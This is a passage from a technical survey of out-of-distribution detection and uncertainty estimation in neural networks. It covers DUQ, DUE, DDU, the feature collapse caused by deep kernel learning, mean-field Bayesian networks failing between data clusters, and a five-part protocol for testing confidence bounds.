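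DUQ was hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes failed attempts to train it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes the failures to the gradient penalty. Training worked after a switch to spectral normalisation, with careful tuning.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead replaces DUQ's feature extractor with a network that has upper and lower Lipschitz bounds built in, so it needs no penalty. Any such network must produce at least as many features as it has input dimensions. The matrices $W_c$ can undo the guarantee, so they need checking too.

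### DUE and the pull of deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning trains a feature extractor and a Gaussian process together, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood. This objective can directly reward feature collapse, even though it averages over functions and so might be expected to protect against overconfidence.

For regression without noise, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

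$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top K^{-1} y - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det K + \text{constant}$$

where $y$ holds the targets and $K$ is the covariance matrix of the training outputs. Take two training inputs with target 1, and let

$$K = s\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $s$ is a trainable scale and ρ is the correlation, which approaches 1 as the two inputs' features come together. The best scale is $s = 1/(1+\rho)$. The first term is then −1 whatever the features are, so only the second term can improve. With the best scale, it equals

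$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

This is 0 for ρ = 0, 1.47 for ρ = 0.9 and 3.80 for ρ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The objective keeps rewarding the network for moving the two inputs' features closer together. Noise in the model bounds the reward but doesn't reverse it here.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk identified this mechanism in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021). They found that it can make deep kernel learning overfit more than an ordinary network. The derivation involves only training inputs, but a network that maps those inputs close together in its features may also map unfamiliar inputs close to them.

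Deterministic uncertainty estimation, or DUE (2021), responds by adding spectral normalisation and residual connections to deep kernel learning. Its Gaussian process uses inducing points, a small set of learned reference points $z_j$ in feature space, so a mean logit has the form

$$\sum_j a_j\, k(h(x), z_j)$$

With a decaying kernel, every term goes to zero as the features move away from all the reference points, and the variance returns to its prior value. This finite approximation therefore keeps a property that SNGP loses by using cosines. The variance still returns to the prior only if the features move away, and the constraint on the feature extractor has the same gaps as SNGP's.

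### DDU: a density for the features

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, the source of the method called DDU, keeps an ordinary softmax classifier. After training, it fits one Gaussian per class to the features:

$$q(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h(x);\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training inputs in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of their features. A low density marks an input as unfamiliar. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax indicates whether the input is ambiguous between known classes. Liu and colleagues made a similar case in 2022, when they called distance to the training data and distance to the decision boundary equally important.

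DDU does not bound the softmax confidence, which can still tend to 1 along a path. It protects against this by rejecting inputs with low feature density. If every $\Sigma_c$ is invertible and the features grow without limit, the density goes to zero, so DDU eventually rejects the input at any positive threshold.

Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller features, and when features shrink, the density can fail as densities over pixels did. Suppose there are 640 features, each class has an identity covariance, and the class means have length 5. A typical training input lies about 25 units from its class mean, because 640 small deviations add up. An input whose features are all zero lies only 5 units from every mean, so its density is higher than that of almost any training input.

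*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* reports that, for networks trained on CIFAR-100, DDU had a detection score of 89.6% on images of house numbers, compared with 88.7% for DUQ and 82.9% for an ensemble. DUQ's score varied much more between runs, with an error margin of 6.3 points compared with 1.6 for DDU.

### Whether the constraint improves detection

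In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ, DDU and DUE as comparable to ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the main evidence they list is the DDU paper's own results. They also cite a 2022 warning from Postels and colleagues that the reliability of these methods is sensitive to architecture and training.

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) isolated the effect of the constraint by training a small convolutional network on half of the CIFAR-10 classes in three versions: plain, with spectral normalisation, and with spectral normalisation and a residual connection. They then trained 32 linear classifiers on each version's frozen features and used the classifiers' disagreement as the detection score. The full constraint raised the AUROC on house numbers from 67.6% to 73.7%. But it lowered the AUROC of a second score, the size of 32 linear functions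 trained to be near zero on familiar features, from 30.5% to 20.2%, further below chance.

This tests the regulariser rather than true distance preservation. The network reduces each image to 256 features and uses max pooling, so none of its three versions can be bi-Lipschitz.

Gillis and Spadon also compared an ordinary Wide ResNet with three trained to resist adversarial attacks, which makes a network respond more smoothly. The AUROC of the disagreement score fell from 92.2% to between 83.6% and 87.5%. They conclude that the quality of the features matters more than smoothness. The evidence is only suggestive, because adversarial training also lowered accuracy from 95.0% to below 90%, and because smoothness concerns only the upper Lipschitz limit, while feature collapse is a failure of the lower one.

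Distances between features can be useful even when the network isn't constrained to preserve distances between inputs. Gillis and Spadon compared softmax confidence with two feature-based scores on an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. One score was the distance to the 50th nearest training image. The other used a Gaussian for each class with a shared covariance, much like DDU's density.

| Score | AUROC, similar photographs | AUROC, less similar images | FPR95, similar photographs |
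|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.9% | 90.9% | 53.1% |
| Gaussian per class | 82.0% | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.7% | 93.4% | 43.0% |

The nearest-neighbour score did best in this test, but it first rescales every feature vector to length one. As an input moves away from the training data along a path on which the features grow, their direction approaches a limit, and so does the score. The score therefore does not guarantee that an input will be flagged as unfamiliar once it is far enough away.

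A learned density isn't reliably better than an ordinary network either. In an ImageNet benchmark in *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that ensembles clearly outperformed a single ordinary network on images of textures and on wildlife photographs. Posterior networks, which fit a density to learned features and use it to set the uncertainty of the class probabilities, were among the worst methods.

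Another option is to take the features from a separate network that was never trained to predict the labels, and so is less likely to discard information the labels don't depend on. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) accept a classifier's prediction only if enough training images lie close to the input in the features of a second, pretrained model. They measured how much accuracy improved on the accepted images, as a share of the largest possible improvement. For one classifier on new ImageNet photographs, the share was 45% with features from DINOv2, a large model trained without labels on 142 million images, 36% with a smaller DINO model trained on ImageNet without labels, and 19% with MobileNet-V2, which was trained on ImageNet with labels.

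These models also differ in size and design, so the labels may not fully explain the difference. All the photographs showed known classes, so the improvement measures the ability to avoid mistakes on familiar kinds of object. The method compares only the directions of the feature vectors, so it has the same weakness far from the data as the nearest-neighbour score.

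## Testing a protected model and finding what the bound misses

Every remedy so far leaves some inputs unprotected. PreLoad fails where the features stop growing, for example, and a certificate for one image covers only small changes to that image. A tester therefore has to try several kinds of input on the finished system and know which kind of guarantee each can refute.

### Five tests in order

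Before the test, the tester sets the rejection threshold on held-out familiar data and freezes the system as users will run it, with the same preprocessing and number of weight draws. Adjusting the threshold after a bad result would tune the system to the test.

The first test measures confidence along many rays from several centres. For almost every direction in a ReLU network, moving the starting point changes only the distance at which the confidence settles, because the paths from both points end in the same outer region. The exceptions include the common case in which only some coordinates grow. In the toy network with the PreLoad class added, this happens when $x_2$ falls without limit. From the origin, both features stay at zero and the three original classes tie at about one third. From $(5, 0)$, the first feature stays at 5 and class 1 has a probability of 0.986 at every distance.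 The centres should therefore include the training mean, the raw origin and several training inputs from each class.

A ray fails if the confidence stays above the threshold as δ grows. High confidence at one finite distance can't refute a guarantee about the limit. But both kinds of limit guarantee are false for a network if, on a ray from the origin and all its neighbours, no hidden unit has a crossing ahead and the slopes send the confidence to 1. If a guarantee caps confidence beyond a stated distance from the training data, a single input past that distance with confidence above the cap refutes it. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because if 1% of directions are bad, 300 random rays still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

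The second test stays inside the permitted input range, with uniform noise, shuffled and blurred training images, blank images, and images with every pixel at an extreme. Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, report perfect classifier confidence on colour images of Gaussian noise, which they detected by other means. (A tester should clip such noise to the valid range.)

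Random noise covers very little of the range, so the tester should also search for inputs that raise the deployed confidence. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) proposes a similar test, which draws inputs from the regions where a model is most certain and checks whether they resemble the training data. A single input with confidence above a ceiling refutes that ceiling for any region containing the input, but it can't refute a limit, which only describes what the confidence approaches as inputs move ever farther from the training data.

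The third test measures confidence in gaps between training clusters. For each input coordinate in turn, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, sorted the dataset by that coordinate, removed the middle third for testing, and trained on the outer two thirds. Random splits hide the problem because most test inputs then have training inputs nearby. A classifier fails if its accuracy drops in the removed third while its confidence stays the same. High confidence there can refute a ceiling over a region that covers the gap, or a ceiling beyond a stated distance if the gap is wide enough. Limit guarantees don't apply inside a gap. Because this test requires retraining, it evaluates the method and not the deployed weights. The tester should also try the deployed network on inputs between its own training clusters.

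The fourth test uses realistic unfamiliar data that was not used in training or tuning. The report should separate near inputs, such as new animals for an animal classifier, from far ones, such as house numbers. For each group, it should give the share accepted at the fixed threshold, the average confidence and the highest confidences. These inputs rarely lie inside a certified region, so a failure usually disproves a claim about detection but not the theorem.

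The last test measures accuracy, calibration and the share of inputs rejected, first on ordinary data and then on mildly corrupted data. It can't refute any of the four guarantees, since even a constant prediction of 1/K satisfies them all, but it shows how much the protection worsens performance on these inputs. If the system rejects 40% of ordinary inputs, the fallback has to handle them.

### Certainty between clusters

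Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent normal distribution and adjusts the means and variances to approximate the Bayesian posterior. Foong, Li and colleagues compared it with other approximations on the gap test. The table gives the average log-likelihood per test input (higher is better) on two of their regression datasets, for networks with one hidden layer of 50 units.

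| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap | Naval, random split | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate (ReLU) | −1.02 | −67.8 | 5.75 | −885.5 |
| Mean-field (ReLU) | −0.75 | −42.4 | 6.04 | −1,961.5 |
| Variational, full covariance (tanh) | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Laplace, tangent approximation (tanh) | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |
| Laplace, sampled weights (tanh) | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.20 |

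On the naval data, the mean-field network does well on random splits but worse than the point estimate in the gap. If its error bars are as wide in the gap as on the random splits, a score of −1,961.5 corresponds to errors of about 63 standard deviations.

Foong and colleagues call the tangent version of Laplace the only method that does well on random splits and avoids catastrophic failure in the gaps. This description is generous, because a score of −15.7 can still correspond to errors of almost seven standard deviations. The sampled version did much better in that gap but fitted ordinary data poorly. Foong and colleagues also used smooth tanh units for Laplace, because the tangent approximation gave uncertainties with sudden jumps when used with ReLUs, whose output gradient changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off. Theorem 2.3 combines ReLUs with the same approximation, so these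 jumps could also appear there and are worth checking for.

The mean-field failure comes from treating the weights as independent. Suppose the training inputs are −1 and 1, and the output is

$$w_1 \max(0, x+1) + w_2 \max(0, x) + w_3 \max(0, x-1)$$

If the weights vary together as $(s, -2s, s)$, where $s$ has variance 1, the output has variance 0 at both training inputs and variance 1 at $x = 0$, which is what we want. If the weights have the same variances (1, 4 and 1) but are independent, the output variance is still 1 at $x = 0$ but rises to 8 at the training input $x = 1$. Reducing the output variance at $x = 1$ to 0.01 requires the variance of $w_1$ to be at most 0.0025, and the output variance at $x = 0$ equals the variance of $w_1$. With independent weights, a good fit at the training inputs therefore removes nearly all the uncertainty between them.

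Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and independent normal weights. If the segment between inputs $p$ and $q$ passes through the origin, and $r$ is a point on it closer to the origin than both, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(r) \le \mathrm{Var}\, f(p) + \mathrm{Var}\, f(q)$$

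A second condition gives the same bound on segments that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. For dropout that leaves the inputs intact, the variance is provably convex, so between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of their variances. Neither theorem depends on the prior or the training procedure.

The inequality also applies if $f$ is a logit. If the logit's variance is 1 at each of two such clusters, its variance between them is at most 2. Under the probit approximation, a mean logit of 3 there gives a confidence of at least 0.90. With the same mean and a variance of 20, the confidence would be 0.73.

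Foong, Burt and colleagues checked whether the exact posterior has the same flaw. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that samples weights from nearly the exact posterior, and exact inference for an infinitely wide network. Both gave much larger variance between two clusters of data than at the clusters, so the flaw came from the approximation.

### Whether deeper networks escape

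With two hidden layers, the restriction disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that independent normal weights can then approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance on a closed and bounded set of inputs. In their construction, one hidden unit supplies the mean. Another is multiplied by an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1, so the absolute value of its output sets the standard deviation.

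The theorem shows that suitable weight distributions exist, but training may not find them. Foong and colleagues compared mean-field networks of various depths with exact infinite-width inference at 300 points on the line between two clusters. The networks' standard deviations between the clusters were often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. Even when they started training from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed it. They conclude that the training objective is at least partly responsible.

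In *Liberty or Depth* (2020), Farquhar, Smith and Gal defend mean-field networks. They read Theorem 3 as a promising result, and in a synthetic test with 100 units per layer, deeper networks showed more uncertainty in the gap between clusters. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) presents the same kind of test with one and three layers, and adds that the experimenters considered temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior against the data. Foong and colleagues used no such temperature and scaled their priors differently. The findings are compatible because deep mean-field networks can be uncertain between clusters even if some trained ones are not, so testers have to measure the specific network they are using.

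The failure can do practical harm. Foong and colleagues ran an active learning experiment on the naval data, which have 11,934 examples and 14 input coordinates. They started each model with five labelled examples and added 50 more where its variance was highest. The table shows the resulting test error, on a scale where always predicting zero gives about 1.

| Method | Chosen by variance | Chosen at random |
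|---|---|---|
| Exact infinite-width network, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The shallow mean-field network selected no points from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, because its predictions there were already confident. For a four-layer mean-field network, selecting points by uncertainty was about as useful as selecting them at random.

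One remedy is to keep the correlations between weights. In their earlier paper, Foong and colleagues found that a full covariance over only the output weights restored uncertainty in the gap on a one-dimensional problem, even with fixed hidden weights. Another is to approximate the distribution over functions directly. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) does this and shows higher uncertainty between clusters on the same two-dimensional example.

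### The prior over functions

Exact inference doesn't guarantee uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs either. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) illustrate this in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* with a model that allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data identify the right one, no uncertainty remains at any input, however unlike the training data. Where uncertainty remains depends on which functions the prior allows, and in a neural network the architecture and the prior over weights together determine which functions those are.

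They tested several priors on inputs drawn from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, treating the task as regression so that they could compute the posterior exactly. With a stationary covariance like the one in the first section, the standard deviation was low around the data and high elsewhere. With the covariance of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, the standard deviation didn't show this pattern. HMC on finite networks produced similar maps of the standard deviation, so the mismatch wasn't an artefact of infinite width.

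ReLU networks without biases are the clearest case because every such function satisfies $f(\delta x) = \delta f(x)$ for positive $\delta$. If a noiseless observation fixes $f(x) = 2$, then $f(1000x) = 2000$ with no uncertainty. At an input of the same length at right angles to $x$, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer retains 90% of its prior variance. Exact inference here therefore gives uncertainty in new directions but none along an observed ray, however distant the input. Biases weaken this effect.

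D'Angelo and Henning extended the test to pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair and an infinitely wide ReLU network. The clothing image with the lowest uncertainty had lower uncertainty than the familiar test digit with the highest. This shows that the two groups' uncertainties overlap, but not how often.

Choosing a better prior is possible in low dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning found that finite networks with cosine activations behaved much like the stationary process. But methods that build a chosen function prior into the weights enforce it only on a selected set of inputs. An engineer who could list the unfamiliar inputs in advance could also train on them directly.

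Henning and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required limited their experiments to low-dimensional problems. But they note that Bayesian networks often detect unfamiliar inputs only slightly better than ordinary ones, and take this as a sign that poor approximations aren't the whole explanation. Raina and Schmah (2025) report a more favourable result in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They compared five Bayesian scores with four deterministic ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training images, and the Bayesian scores beat their deterministic counterparts. So few images leave many weights undetermined, which is when averaging over their possible values helps most. The result doesn't contradict the theoretical objection, because a prior can help on one pair of image collections without helping in general.

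### Weights that the data leave free

Averaging over undetermined weights can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used HMC to average over the weights of a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The averaged model beat a point estimate by over five percentage points on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated images it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the point estimate.

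Their explanation starts with pixels that are black in every training image, such as those in the corners of handwritten digits. The weights attached to these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so the data don't constrain them and their posterior equals their prior. Suppose there are 100 such pixels and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. If a corruption raises all of them to 0.5, every first-layer unit receives a random addition with a standard deviation of 0.5. Training a point estimate pushes unused weights to zero, so these pixels don't affect its output. The same happens with any linear combination of inputs that is zero throughout the training data.

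In smaller convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a Bayesian average with one choice of prior did no better than random guessing on brightened and foggy digits, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On house numbers converted to greyscale, the Bayesian networks were almost 20 points less accurate than a point estimate. On STL-10 photographs, however, the Bayesian network trained on CIFAR-10 outperformed the point estimate and was second only to the ensemble.

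These figures measure accuracy, so they don't refute any bound on confidence. A Bayesian average that misclassifies a foggy digit with low confidence still triggers the fallback. The results do show that a low-confidence answer isn't always the best one available.

The two-class approximation of Kristiadi and colleagues avoids this loss of accuracy because it keeps the predictions of the trained weights. Izmailov and colleagues also explain why many approximate methods don't have this problem, so good results from an approximation that takes little compute are poor evidence about the exact posterior.

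Their remedy is a prior with low variance in the directions the training inputs never use, which improved accuracy under shift. But with this prior, an input must also lie farther out in those directions before the network's confidence drops. If the weight on an unused pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, the pixel adds noise of standard deviation 1 once its value reaches 10, whereas with a weight standard deviation of 0.001, its value must reach 1,000 to add the same noise. An engineer who adopts this prior should rerun the ray test along the unused directions.

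### Far inputs with known answers

A model can also be wrong to be uncertain far from its training data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to data from a periodic function, one with the usual stationary covariance and one that allowed only periodic functions. The periodic one had about half the error on held-out data (0.014 compared with 0.029), but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. It was confident far from the data, and this confidence was correct because the function repeats.

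*Exactness at Inference* measures how badly distance from the training data can rank such inputs. The target is $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, with 1,200 training points at radii between 1 and 2.2 and queries at radii between 2.2 and 4. The training points cover values of $x^2 + y^2$ from 1 to 4.84, and the sine repeats every 6.28. At radius 3, the sum is 9, where the sine has the same value as at 2.72, so the training data already contain the answer. The query at radius 2.5 is closer to the training data, but its sum is 6.25, which has no equivalent in the training range, so the data leave its answer open.

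The data and the periodic rule determine the answers to 56.3% of the queries. These queries are farther from the nearest training point than the others, with an average distance of 1.16 compared with 0.82. The six networks in an ensemble also disagreed more on them, with an average disagreement of 0.78 compared with 0.57. Distance and disagreement were therefore both worse than chance at identifying the undetermined queries. Given a random pair of one determined and one undetermined query, distance ranked them in the wrong order 69% of the time and disagreement 67%.

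The paper describes a distance detector's rejection of the determined queries as false abstention, but whether it is false depends on which model would answer them. A formula-search program recovered the exact function and answered those queries to within rounding error. The neural ensemble had an average error of 4.43 on them, even though the function's values stay between −1 and 1, so a detector attached to the ensemble correctly rejected them.

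The ensemble's disagreement was less than a quarter of its error on both groups, so it gave little warning of the error. The experiment uses a single artificial function, and "determined" means determined by a rule that the network never learned. A tester should distinguish whether the data settle the answer from whether this network would get it right, and a confidence bound should depend on the second.

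### When detection can be learned

Any detector trained only on familiar inputs needs some assumption about unfamiliar ones. In 2022, Fang and colleagues formalized the problem of learning from samples of the familiar distribution alone to separate new familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They proved that this can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. For example, no detector can avoid all errors if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can produce the same input.

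In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish two forms of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if a fixed number of samples, known in advance, is enough to reach a given error rate. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always reaches that rate eventually, but the number of samples needed depends on the distribution.

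| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| They are always more than a distance τ apart | Yes | If the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never coincide, and one distribution has a density that varies smoothly enough | Yes | If the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
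| They never coincide, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region with a density | Yes | No |

The first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Suppose the training inputs are a thousand points between 0 and 1. The familiar inputs might fill the whole interval, or they might be just those thousand points, with every input between them unfamiliar. The samples fit both cases, so no detector trained on them can be right about the gaps in both.

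In the second row, it is enough to accept inputs that lie within τ of some training input and reject all others. Every unfamiliar input is more than τ from every familiar one, so this rule never accepts an unfamiliar input. It may reject familiar inputs at first, but with more data the accepted region grows to cover them.

How much data this takes depends on the dimension. Suppose a cube with sides of length 1 is divided into cells so small that any two points in the same cell are at most τ = 0.1 apart. One training input in each cell is enough, which means 225 inputs in two dimensions and about $10^{15}$ in ten. Real data often occupy a small part of the space and need fewer, but something "learnable" in this sense can still require an impractical amount of data.

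A confidence ceiling that applies beyond a stated distance relies on the same kind of separation. If every unfamiliar input is more than $r$ from the training data, a network with confidence near $1/K$ beyond $r$ will reject them all. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs closer than $r$.

The convex case is riskier because its rule accepts everything in the smallest convex region that contains the training inputs. If those inputs form two clusters, the region includes the gap between them, where the third test checks for false confidence.

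Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which depends on how many inputs the permitted distributions can divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way. If there is no limit to this number, and the assumptions restrict only where inputs can occur and not how often, then no fixed sample size is enough for detection. A finite limit would guarantee learnability in ordinary classification, but detection can be impossible even when the limit is 1.

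None of these theorems rules out good results on a particular benchmark. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a wide separation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. High scores on far inputs therefore can't replace a test on near ones.

### Near and far inputs in recent comparisons

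Gillis and Spadon (2026) compared three scores, all of which did better on the less similar images. The Gaussian fitted to each class beat softmax confidence there but lost to it on the similar images. A single average over both groups would have hidden this reversal.

The overview figure in Gillis and Trappenberg's survey doesn't show how a method handles inputs near the training data, because it combines detection and calibration into one grade per method. Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations to a Bayesian posterior that take little compute often differ substantially from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) reference.

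Tests by Schreyer and colleagues show why one score is rarely enough. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, together with a small classifier. They combined the classifier's confidence with the reconstruction error and the distance to the nearest training inputs. Distance and reconstruction error flagged the noise images to which the classifier had given perfect confidence. Blurred photographs had a lower reconstruction error than the training images, but distance and confidence flagged them.

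On MNIST digits with distortions such as flips and noise, filtering by the combined score raised a separate classifier's F1 score, which balances missed and false detections, from 0.76 to 0.90. Reports of a filtered system's accuracy should include the share of inputs it kept, because discarding the hardest inputs raises accuracy without improving the classifier.

The combined score couldn't detect a flipped 5 that looks like a 2. Schreyer and colleagues call such images imposters and removed them from the later analysis, so the reported improvement doesn't cover them. Imposters are the extreme case of near inputs because they are close to the training data by every measure. The network's confidence is reasonable given the image alone, and only outside information, such as the camera's orientation, could reveal the error.
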